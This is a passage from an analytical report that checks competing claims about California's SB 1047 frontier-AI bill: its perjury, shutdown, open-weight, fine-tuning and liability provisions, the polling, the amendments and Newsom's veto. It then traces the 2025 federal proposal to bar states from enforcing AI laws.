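Under the standard Brookings quotes, a person commits perjury in California only by "willfully" stating that information is true while knowing that it is false. Andreessen Horowitz, citing the state's jury instructions, described willfulness as being willing to commit the act and knowing the relevant facts. An officer who certified, after honest testing, that a model was unlikely to help anyone build a weapon would not have committed perjury if somebody later used it to build one. An officer who had seen test results showing the danger and certified the opposite could have faced prosecution. So could one who invented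 the tests, because the June text required the certificate to describe how the officer had checked compliance.

Wiener said that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury." Andreessen Horowitz accepted that he was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct but argued that the certificate called for judgements that nobody could make precisely, such as the "magnitude" of harms a model might reasonably cause. The firm said an officer might then face criminal liability for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". This does not follow from the firm's own definition, because an officer who has not thought of a danger does not know about it. The firm was more persuasive when it predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every imaginable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. It supported this prediction with research on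 overloaded financial disclosures.

Y Combinator's claim was **false** of every version. A more extreme claim, that the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" to jail people for "thoughtcrime", was also false. The June text let the Division review certificates, accredit auditors, issue guidance and advise the attorney general, but not arrest or prosecute anyone.

A narrower statement by Andreessen Horowitz was **accurate**. Wiener quoted the firm as warning of "civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers" and called this misleading, but perjury is a crime and the bill extended it to a new kind of document. In its reply, however, the firm applied the warning to "startups and their founders", which is accurate only for startups that train covered models.

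The final version replaced the certificate with a signed statement to the attorney general and dropped the penalty of perjury. From then on, even the narrower warning about criminal liability was **true of another version**. Brookings doubted that the change would matter much in practice, since prosecutors rarely charge perjury and seldom win a conviction. It also noted the concern that an ambitious prosecutor might have used the perjury clause in bad faith against a company.

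### The shutdown clause and open-weight models

Every version required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". A company can build this capability for a model it keeps on its own servers, but if it publishes the model's weights (the trained parameters), it cannot shut down the copies on other people's computers. If the duty extended to those copies, nobody could lawfully release an open-weight covered model.

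The June text defined a full shutdown as stopping three things:

1. Any training run for such a model
2. "A covered model"
3. Every covered model derivative "controlled by a developer"

The words "controlled by a developer" appear in the third item but not in the second. Andreessen Horowitz concluded that the duty covered "all covered models, whether in the control of the developer or not". This is a natural way to read the list, because drafters who limit one item but not another usually intend the difference.

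But the same text defined "covered model derivative" to include "an unmodified copy of a covered model". Any downloaded copy of an open-weight model fits this definition, so the third item would apply to it, and a developer would need to be able to stop it only while it was under the developer's control. On this reading, the second item refers to the developer's own original. However, a downloaded copy also fits the definition of a covered model, because its training used more than 10^26 operations. The text did not settle which definition should prevail.

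The claim that the clause would end open-weight release was therefore a **disputed reading** of the text from 20 June until the August amendments. Wiener's denial was also a disputed reading. He wrote that the June amendments had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. That was certainly his intention, but it was not clear from the wording. Brookings also treated this case as ambiguous.

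The June amendments had removed a stronger protection. The 5 June text excluded models that people had obtained under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. This describes, in a roundabout way, an ordinary open-source licence, which anyone may accept. The Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The Assembly committee then simplified the definition, dropped the exclusion and announced that the open-source community could "rest easy".

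Brookings was too generous in describing the earlier versions as unambiguously requiring developer control. In February and April, a full shutdown covered copies in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", without specifying that this person was the developer. Elsewhere in the bill, "person" meant almost any individual or private organisation. Open-weight developers therefore also had grounds for concern then. The final version reads "a covered model controlled by a developer", so the claim was **false** after 22 August.

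Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that all models would need a kill switch, because developers cannot know before training whether a model will be covered. This was false under the July text, because developers plan their computing budgets in advance and the cost test used prices "at the start of training". The argument would have worked against the spring version's "similar performance" test, since nobody can be sure how a model will score before it is trained.

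The clause on release gave open-weight developers a better reason for concern. From 20 June, the bill would have barred developers from publishing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or its derivatives would cause or enable a critical harm. Derivatives included copies that other people had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the computing power that made a model covered. Developers would therefore have had to consider how others might alter a model after its release. Major changes can cost little; Brookings cites a case in which people removed the safeguards from open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

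The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could keep a model safe through so much alteration. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. OpenAI's guidance indicated that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of the training total. The committee kept the threshold anyway and gave the Division power to change it.

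Wiener's assurance that the bill did "nothing to stifle" open-source development was too strong a description of its duties, because publishing the weights of a covered model carried a legal risk that depended on what courts considered reasonable. "De facto ban" is a forecast of how developers would respond to that risk. In the summer of 2024, that forecast applied only to future models because, as Wiener pointed out, no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations.

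### Startups, academics and people who fine-tune

No version exempted startups or universities by name. From June onward, the high cost of training a covered model protected them, but a two-year-old company that spent $150 million on computing power for one model would have had the same duties as Google. Andreessen Horowitz was therefore right that the bill had "no carve out for startups". Wiener told founders without qualification that startups "aren't covered", which was wrong.

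The firm went further and wrote that early-stage startups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million, citing the fact that investors had given several companies more than that. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of training a single model, and a company's funding also pays for salaries, offices, failed experiments and running the product. The claim that the bill covered startups and academics was **false** from 5 June onward if it meant such groups in general. It was **true of another version** if critics meant the spring text, because that version's "similar performance" test had no cost threshold and could have covered a university laboratory with an efficient training method.

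The dispute over fine-tuning depended on two definitions. Andreessen Horowitz said that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs" and that anybody who modified a covered model "in any way will be subject to the law". It based the second claim on the definition of a covered model derivative, which included copies with small modifications and set no minimum for computing power or cost.

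The bill's duties for covered models fell on the "developer". The June text defined a developer as "a person that performs the initial training of a covered model", either by training one from the beginning or by fine-tuning an existing one with enough computing power to cross the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. A student who fine-tuned a covered model with a thousandth of that amount was not a developer and had no duties. The company that originally trained the model remained responsible for the student's copy. The claim about "anyone" who modifies a model was therefore **false**, and Brookings also traced it to a misreading of "developer".

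The phrase "regardless of training costs" was closer to the truth. The June and July versions set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. At $1 for every 10^18 operations, reaching the threshold would have cost $30 million. If computing power later became ten times cheaper, it would have cost $3 million, which many startups can afford. The firm was correct that the $100 million test would not have protected startups in that case, though they would still have needed an enormous amount of computing power to reach the threshold.

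Wiener therefore also misdescribed the bill when he wrote that "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered". That fitted the 5 June version but not the one current when he sent the letter, so the claim was **true of another version**. Elsewhere in the letter he gave the rule correctly, mentioning developers who "use massive amounts of compute significantly finetuning a model". The Assembly committee made the same mistake in the synopsis of an analysis that set out the fine-tuning rule two pages later.

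Andreessen Horowitz misapplied the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. It counted "at least three existing models" above that threshold, naming Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4, and predicted that the number of covered models would triple within a year. But the threshold applied only to someone fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The firm had compared it with the computing power used to train these models from scratch, for which the threshold was 10^26 operations, and none of the three met the bill's definition of a covered model.

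The final version added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, and it appears to contain a drafting error. Its definition of a covered model derivative included copies fine-tuned below the computing threshold only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, a copy that someone fine-tuned for $500 was neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless that person had also combined it with other software. The original developer could have argued that its duties did not extend to cheaply altered copies, which were the ones that worried the Assembly committee.

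### Whether the bill created new liability

Wiener discussed lawsuits under the heading "False claim that SB 1047 creates new liability for startups". His main argument, a fair one, was that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer, large or small, under tort law (the law of civil wrongs). The bill created no new liability for a startup below the thresholds in its role as a developer of AI models.

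The claim that SB 1047 created "no new liability" was **false** of the bill in general. Section 22606 allowed the attorney general to seek fines of up to 10% of a model's cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The bill also created duties that negligence law does not impose, such as reporting safety incidents within 72 hours. Section 22608 made these duties and penalties "cumulative with any other duties or obligations", so people who suffered harm kept their right to sue.

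Wiener, the bill's sponsor, did not deny this consistently. A few lines below the heading, he referred to "the liability created by SB 1047" and argued that it was narrower than existing law. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". This was **false**, because the June text contained no such limit. The Assembly committee's summary described court orders and damages as requiring harm or an imminent threat, but it listed the fines separately, without that condition. Brookings likewise describes the pre-August bill as allowing suits over negligent safety practices before any harm.

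Andreessen Horowitz correctly answered that the bill expanded liability, and it listed the new duties and penalties with section numbers. Its account of existing law was weaker. The firm argued that software developers face little tort liability because contracts with users bar negligence claims for "pure economic loss". But the bill mainly concerned deaths, injuries and damage to infrastructure, and most victims would have had no contract with the developer.

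The August amendments moved the bill toward Wiener's description. Fines now required a violation that caused death, bodily harm, theft or damage to property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings summarised this as allowing the attorney general to sue only when critical harm had occurred or was imminent. The text was broader. The harm did not have to be "critical", and section 22606 listed court orders separately from fines, with no requirement of harm. The blogger thezvi made this last point in *Guide to SB 1047*, explaining that a developer who failed to take reasonable care could still face an injunction.

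Brookings also wrote that the bill "largely clarifies" what reasonable care already meant for AI developers. This is a **disputed reading**. Even without SB 1047, a court might well have expected a careful developer to test its model, but it would have had no basis for requiring an annual outside audit or a published safety plan.

### How supporters described the bill

Wiener called SB 1047 "a focused, narrow, and light touch approach". "Light touch" is a value judgement, but he supported it with claims about the bill's text. He wrote, accurately, that the bill did not ban models above a certain size. He also wrote that developers would not need "permission or a license from the government" to train or release a model.

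The second claim is harder to judge against the June text, which would have required developers, beginning in 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance before using or releasing a covered model. Private auditors accredited by the Frontier Model Division would have issued the certificates. Wiener's sentence was literally correct because the government itself would not have approved any model. The Assembly committee's broader statement that the bill did "not create a state-sponsored licensing regime" was a **disputed reading**, because release would have depended on a certificate from a state-accredited auditor. The final version required annual audits but did not make a certificate a condition of release, so the committee's statement was accurate for that version.

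Wiener also rejected the prediction that companies would leave California, saying that the bill applied to any developer "doing business in California". The bill's definitions of "developer" and "person" did not include that condition, though he may have been relying on the general limits to a state's power over outsiders. The definitions did not mention location at all, so Y Combinator's earlier claim that companies elsewhere would be "free from this burden as written" was false. Andreessen Horowitz noticed the missing condition and argued that a law requiring no connection to California would be unconstitutional.

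Supporters said the August amendments "eliminated" the Frontier Model Division. This was **accurate**, since the amendments removed the office from the text, but other state bodies would do most of its important work. The attorney general would receive developers' statements and incident reports, while the Government Operations Agency, an existing department, would issue rules for auditors and update the computing thresholds every year. The Board of Frontier Models, originally meant to supervise the Division, would have to approve the new thresholds. The board grew from five members to nine, though Brookings called it "streamlined". Anyone who took "elimination" to mean that no state body would oversee the field, or that the legislature had fixed the thresholds permanently, would have been mistaken.

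### The argument from vagueness

Critics accused of inaccuracy replied that a cautious company has to plan for the worst plausible interpretation when a bill's duties are vague and officials can move its thresholds. They argued that warning others about that interpretation is not dishonest. Andreessen Horowitz argued that courts might eventually clarify the terms, but that developers would hold back in the meantime. It added that vagueness is itself a constitutional problem, particularly in laws with criminal penalties.

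Some of the firm's examples were poor. It objected that the definition of artificial intelligence contained undefined words such as "outputs" and "environments", and might take in "ordinary tools". Y Combinator had suggested that the bill could cover Google's search algorithm. The definition was broad, but the bill covered only systems that also met its tests for computing power and cost. Those tests excluded ordinary software however a judge might interpret "environments".

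Critics had a stronger case against "reasonable assurance", the standard in the bill before August. Reasonable care has centuries of court decisions behind it, as Brookings points out, and reasonable assurance was much less established. A developer could know that the standard didn't require certainty and still not know how much testing would be enough. The final version gave more guidance by listing considerations for the court, including how a developer's safety plan compared with those of similar companies, although these were "relevant but not conclusive".

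The critics' case was strongest on the adjustable thresholds, especially the one for fine-tuning. Andreessen Horowitz overstated it by claiming that the bill put "no requirements or guardrails" on the Division. The June text required new thresholds to reflect scientific literature and accepted standards and to target the models posing the greatest risk, and it did not let the Division change the $100 million minimum for newly trained models. But fine-tuned models had no minimum cost, and from 2027 the Division could decide how much computing power made them covered. The Assembly committee had justified this authority by observing that very little fine-tuning might make a safe model dangerous. A regulator who accepted that reasoning could have set the threshold low enough to include startups and university laboratories.

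On 2 August, it was false that the bill applied to everyone who modified a covered model, but reasonable to warn that officials could later extend it to many of these people. Three weeks later, the $10 million minimum, which the Government Operations Agency could not change, removed most of that risk.

The bill's vagueness does not excuse the claims about jail and guarantees, because perjury required a knowing lie under settled law, and from 5 June the bill expressly stated that it did not require certainty. If developers could not be sure what the shutdown clause meant, neither could Wiener. He had less excuse than they did for presenting one reading as the only one, because as the sponsor he could propose an amendment to fix the wording.

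## How claims about SB 1047 affected its amendments and veto

In August 2024, Wiener amended the shutdown clause and much of the other wording that critics had attacked. By then, claims about SB 1047 had spread from venture capitalists to members of Congress, and some people kept repeating them after the clauses had changed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September but did not cite jail, guarantees or kill switches among his reasons.

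### From investors to Congress

The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May, and opponents stepped up their campaign in June. On 19 June, Andreessen Horowitz published a Q&A with one of its partners, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), which said that developers would have to certify their models as safe before training them. Under the text of 5 June, only developers who wanted the limited duty exemption had to show this in advance, and amendments removed the exemption the day after the Q&A appeared. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* had also treated the optional exemption as a duty to guarantee that nobody could misuse a model.

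On 21 June, Y Combinator sent a letter signed by more than 140 startup founders to the chairs of two Assembly committees. The firm's head of public policy said it had "bubbled up" from the founders in under 48 hours, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). The bill had changed on 20 June, so few signatories can have read the version that was current when the letter appeared. The letter claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener told Politico that the risk of prison was "completely and utterly untrue". This was slightly overstated, since prosecutors could have charged an officer who knowingly lied in a certificate.

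Fei-Fei Li gave the campaign a more respected voice on 6 August with *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (Li, 2024), an opinion article for *Fortune* that did not mention jail. She wrote that a "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community", but whether the shutdown duty covered downloaded copies was still disputed at that date. She also wrote that the bill regulated models above a computing threshold "or" a $100 million cost, when a newly trained model had to exceed both. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that developers had to guard against specific critical harms, not predict every use. The California Chamber of Commerce publicised Li's article the day after it appeared, in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats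 Democracy* that neither *Fortune* nor the politicians who later cited Li mentioned that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company.

On 7 August, Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener, arguing that nobody would build a product on an AI system if its developer "could pull the plug at any time". She also wrote that the bill "requires firms to adhere to voluntary guidance" from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and that this guidance did not yet exist. The bill only required developers to consider such guidance, so her claim that they had to adhere to it was false. Wiener (2024) did not point this out in his reply of 11 August, but argued that NIST had published a detailed draft in July. He also said the shutdown clause was already clear.

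Four days later, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this a rare move into state politics. The eight repeated Lofgren's sentence about NIST almost word for word, as quoted in Lovely's *Lies and deception*. They also objected that it was hard "to certify certain outcomes", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). On the same day, an Assembly committee approved amendments replacing the certificates. In *Setting the Record Straight*, written for Encode Justice, a youth group that backed the bill, Gandhi finally answered the NIST claim directly, saying that the bill did not require adherence.

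Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, followed on 16 August, citing Li and calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" (Fortune, 2024). Lovely reports that OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members in its letter opposing the bill. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener observed that the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". The claims became harder to check as more prominent people took them up. Anyone could check the founders' claim about perjury against the bill's text, but Pelosi's remark didn't refer to a particular clause.

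Some opponents changed their arguments when the text changed, and their remaining objections did not depend on the inaccurate claims. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Speaker of the Assembly that Wiener had made "great improvements". They dropped their claims about the kill switch and adhering to NIST guidance, but still opposed the bill because they thought the science of AI safety was immature and the subject belonged to Congress. Another group of opponents conceded in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), published on 27 August, that backers had accepted amendments in good faith, but objected to regulating the development of models at all.

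Some claims about SB 1047 were not updated after the bill was amended. In an August letter, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA 2024) quoted fines based on the cost "to develop the covered model", but the legislature had replaced that wording on 3 July with a share of computing costs. After the final amendments, the law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that open-source companies could not ensure that an "off switch" was effective, although the shutdown duty by then covered only models that the developer controlled.

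### How news outlets handled the dispute

A few days before the August amendments, The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* quoted the jail claim and explained that it was based on a developer committing perjury by lying to the state about a model's design or testing. Readers could see from this that an honest mistake was not a crime. But the article also repeated Li's error about the thresholds, describing the bill as covering systems above the cost limit "or" the computing limit.

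Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, checked more of the opponents' claims for *The Nation*. He quoted the clause stating that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty to rebut Andreessen Horowitz's claim that developers had to certify that their models could not cause harm. He was less careful with the sponsor's claims. He relied on Wiener's account of what the shutdown clause was meant to do about open-source models, although its wording was ambiguous. He also repeated that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, although its definitions did not contain that condition.

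Other reporters mostly presented the two sides' competing claims. Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (*Fortune*, July 2024) opened with Wiener's comparison of the dispute to the gang war in *West Side Story*. She quoted his claim that the attorney general could sue only "if a catastrophe then occurs", but did not compare it with the bill's text, which allowed fines before any harm. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that Y Combinator had "noted" that companies outside California would escape the rules, which presented a false claim as fact. Politico printed the jail claim and Wiener's denial without explaining what perjury requires.

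Goldman's approach had the advantage of including Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, who supported making developers more accountable but pointed out that public bodies and groups of researchers also train large models. Lovely's article presented the dispute as industry against the public, which left little room for such a critic. By the time of the veto, at least one newspaper described the shutdown clause correctly. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) said the duty applied to models that companies "directly control".

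### The opinion polls

Support for the bill in polls ranged from 28% to 80%, depending on who asked and how. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's backers, commissioned a poll from David Binder Research. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, ran several, including *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). AIPI wrote the questions for another, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it...*, with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a survey by the firm Bold Decision, reported in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). Economic Security California Action, another backer, published a national poll by YouGov.

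| Poll, 2024 | Commissioned or promoted by | Sample | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder, May | A backer | Likely California voters | 77% | Not given in press reports |
| AIPI, 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov, 11–13 September | A backer | 1,136 voters nationwide | 80% | Not given in press reports |
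| AIPI and Ball, 13–14 September | AIPI, with a critic | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% |

AIPI's July question described a law that would require companies "that develop advanced AI" to conduct safety tests and make them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". Respondents then read arguments from both sides. The question conveyed the bill's main idea but left out one reason to support it, the $100 million threshold, and two reasons to oppose it, the perjury clause and the possibility of fines before any harm occurred. In a later question, 73% supported a shutdown requirement that AIPI described as covering only models the developer still held, as Wiener read the clause. Only 53% supported creating the Frontier Model Division.

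Bold Decision first told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs. It then said that SB 1047 would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and that small startups could pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they didn't implement "orders from state bureaucrats". It also told respondents that some people said such rules could drive companies away. It gave no argument for the bill and didn't mention catastrophes.

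The Chamber's question described the bill poorly. The Division would have issued guidance and accredited auditors, but it would not have decided how companies built their models. The fines were for breaking duties set out in the bill itself, and the attorney general had to seek them in court. For a model that used $100 million of computing power, the maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Fines in the tens of millions were therefore possible, but a company spending that much on one model is unlikely to be a small startup. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Chamber spokesperson told The American Prospect that it came directly from language in the bill.

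The backers' polls also warrant some caution. Politico and Gandhi both quoted Binder's 77% without the question that produced it. YouGov asked about SB 1047 in question 34 of its survey, after many other questions that could have influenced the answer. AIPI found 65% support in its *Poll* in early August and 70% later that month, but it wrote those questions without help from an opponent of the bill.

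The poll that AIPI wrote with Ball is the most useful. It listed safety protocols, audits, certificates of compliance, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general, and then described the fear that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. Two details differed slightly from the final text, under which companies would have submitted statements instead of certificates and the board would have shared its powers with the Government Operations Agency. Even after being given the opponents' case, voters supported the bill by more than two to one. They may not have cared much about it, though. In AIPI's July poll, 47% said that their representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote.

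### Where the August amendments came from

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments on 15 August. Three weeks earlier, the AI developer Anthropic (2024) had sent the committee's chair a list of six major and nine minor changes, promising its support if the legislature made all of them. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and ‘water down’ California's AI regulation* reported that Wiener publicly credited the company and "many others in the industry". Calvin explained the amendments on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

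Of the amendments, the removal of the perjury clause was probably the one most influenced by a false claim. Anthropic had asked for the removal, but only as a minor point, because criminal penalties were "not essential" to the bill. The false claim about jail had been spreading since June, and when Wiener announced the amendment, his office still maintained that opponents had misrepresented the clause. Removing it was an easy way to end the argument, and it also addressed the accurate complaint that the bill created some criminal liability.

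The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" addressed the sound objection that the old standard was vague. Calvin called reasonable care the most common standard in tort law. The change also reflected Anthropic's letter, which had proposed that courts consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. Anthropic wanted that test to apply after a catastrophe, but the final bill made reasonable care a general duty.

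The new shutdown wording's limit to models "controlled by a developer" matches Andreessen Horowitz's complaint of 2 August that the limit applied only to derivatives. Wiener was still denying the problem on 11 August. Anthropic had not asked for the new wording. It wanted to stop courts from ordering a company to delete a model entirely, and Calvin reported that the bill no longer named deletion or full shutdown as remedies. It is hard to see what else the extra words were for, but Andreessen Horowitz's influence is inferred from the wording and the dates, because Calvin's overview does not mention the correction.

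Anthropic's influence is clearest in the removal of the Frontier Model Division. The company had proposed abolishing the Division and letting the Government Operations Agency raise the threshold for covered models. The amendments moved power over the threshold to that agency, but they also let it write binding rules for auditors, which Anthropic had not wanted. However, The Markup reported that Wiener had already told a Y Combinator audience in July that he was open to dropping the Division.

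Anthropic's main demand was to limit lawsuits before any harm had occurred, and the resulting limits were a compromise over policy. The company argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so the state should mostly punish companies whose poor plans contributed to a disaster. Wiener was reluctant to go that far, according to Lovely. The final bill narrowed the fines but still allowed court orders before any harm.

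Several smaller changes also matched Anthropic's list. Anthropic had suggested that fine-tuning should count only if it cost more than $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The legislature adopted the $10 million figure and deleted the rules on uniform pricing. But it kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the requirement that cloud companies check large customers, both of which Anthropic had opposed.

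Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original". The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It partly blamed the bill's supporters for the scale of the opposition, because they had been slow to remove unnecessary burdens. Lovely blamed misleading claims by investors. The amendments give some support to both explanations, but most were responses to people who had identified a particular clause.

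Even after the changes, the bill had less support in the legislature than it had earlier in the year. The Assembly approved it 49–15 and the Senate 29–9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, two press releases from Wiener's office. Only one senator had voted against the stricter version in May.

### The veto message and the final text

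Newsom's central complaint was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) correctly wrote that the bill did not consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or handled sensitive data.

Governor Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This reading is disputed. A developer would have had the same duties even if its customers used a covered model only to summarise emails, but those duties were about preventing critical harms, and the bill set no standard for summarising emails. Newsom also described the Board of Frontier Models as overseeing "the development of these models", when its job was to supervise the Government Operations Agency's work and approve its thresholds for covered models.

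Newsom warned that smaller models might become just as dangerous as larger ones, which would leave the public with a "false sense of security". This was a reasonable forecast, and the "similar performance" test in early versions of the bill had partly addressed the problem. Newsom also called for rules that could adapt to new technology, and the yearly updates to the computing thresholds would have partly met that demand.

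Newsom's veto message contains arguments that opponents had made in August, though it does not mention perjury, guarantees, kill switches or open-source software. Li had called the threshold arbitrary and complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes, and Newsom chose her to help lead work on new rules, Fortune (2024) reported. Lofgren had written of the need "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and the veto message uses exactly the same words. The governor's staff may have borrowed them, but the phrase is ordinary enough that both could have written it independently.

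### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Supporters of the bill mostly blamed lobbying. The American Prospect reported that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom, and that Y Combinator hired another with ties to the governor. The magazine also calculated that Lofgren, Eshoo and Ro Khanna had together received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, their investors, other software companies and those firms' employees. Such donations are unsurprising because all three represented parts of Silicon Valley, and the total does not show that money changed their views. The hirings also do not show what Newsom heard from the lobbyists or whether it persuaded him.

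Newsom's earlier remarks partly support his own explanation. In May, before Y Combinator's letter and Li's article, he told an audience that California could end up in a "perilous position" if it overregulated AI. He also signed 17 other AI bills that year, according to a lawyer quoted in Roll Call, many of them about particular uses such as deepfakes. But Wiener complained in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that he would have welcomed these criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. The successor law that Newsom signed in 2025 also uses a computing threshold, so he evidently did not always object to using size as a test.

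Political caution could also explain Newsom's decision. Pelosi and eight House Democrats had opposed the bill, which made it easier for him to reject a bill from his own party. Vetoing it while setting up a new expert group let him avoid a fight with the industry without dismissing the risks. Public opinion put little pressure on him to sign it. In AIPI's July poll, 52% wanted him to sign the bill and 14% wanted a veto, but a third were unsure.

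These explanations are compatible, and the public record does not show how much each mattered. Internal analyses from the governor's office would help, especially any written before the summer. Staff objections to size-based rules in the spring would support his stated reasons. A draft signing message that became a veto after meetings with investors would suggest lobbying, and advice about Pelosi or future donors would suggest political caution. For now, the best evidence is the timing of his warning in May, which makes it unlikely that the claims about jail and kill switches created his doubts. The opposition those claims helped build may still have made a veto easier.

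## The proposed federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, 2025

In May 2025, Republicans in the US House of Representatives proposed to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. They put this moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. Supporters wanted to prevent a patchwork of state rules and often mentioned 1,000 state AI bills. Opponents objected that Congress had no federal rules ready to replace the state ones.

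Putting the ban in a reconciliation bill affected its wording. The Senate can pass such a bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but the Byrd rule excludes provisions that do not affect the budget or affect it only incidentally. The Senate parliamentarian advises on what complies. A plain ban on enforcing state laws has little to do with the budget, so senators who wanted to keep it had to tie it to federal funding.

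### Five versions in seven weeks

The ban's original wording, dated 11 May, was in section 43201(c) of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025). Under it, no state or local government could "enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The definition of an automated decision system included statistical modelling that produces a score or recommendation, so the ban could have applied to far more than chatbots.

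A rule of construction listed the exceptions. States could still enforce laws that mainly helped companies deploy AI. They could also enforce a "generally applicable law", one not aimed specifically at AI, if it treated AI "in the same manner" as other systems with comparable functions.

The U.S. House of Representatives passed the package, *H.R. 1* (2025), on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. In the passed text, the ban no longer covered any provision whose violation "carries a criminal penalty", and it applied only to AI "entered into interstate commerce". Neither change appears in a print of the bill dated 21 May, so members had about a day to notice them. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and were meant to protect enforcement of laws against child sexual abuse material.

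On 5 June Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, released a different text, which the campaign group TCAI reprinted in full in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). Cruz's text attached the moratorium to the federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections. It kept the exception for generally applicable laws and dropped the "same manner" test, but it also dropped the exception for criminal penalties.

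Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) wrongly described this version as dropping the moratorium. The text had a subsection headed "Moratorium", which barred every "eligible entity" from enforcing its AI laws for ten years. The eligible entities were the 56 states and territories in the broadband program, whether or not they wanted new money.

On 25 June Cruz's committee published another version, which called the moratorium a "temporary pause", and revised it two days later. On 29 June Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium, announced a compromise. The text of the compromise is in the U.S. Senate document *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*.

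| Version, 2025 | Length | Who could not enforce AI laws | Generally applicable laws | Criminal penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, 11 May | 10 years | All states and local governments | Exempt if they treated comparable systems alike | No exception |
| House-passed, 22 May | 10 years | All states and local governments | Exempt on the same condition | Exempt |
| Senate Commerce, 5 June | 10 years | All states and territories eligible for BEAD, which could lose their grants | Exempt | No exception |
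| "Temporary pause", 25 June | 10 years | States receiving a new commitment of BEAD money; from 27 June, states taking part of a new $500 million | Exempt | Apparently no exception |
| Blackburn-Cruz, 29 June | 5 years | States taking part of the new $500 million | Exempt, with named examples, if they caused no "undue or disproportionate burden" | No exception |

### Enforcing laws and passing them

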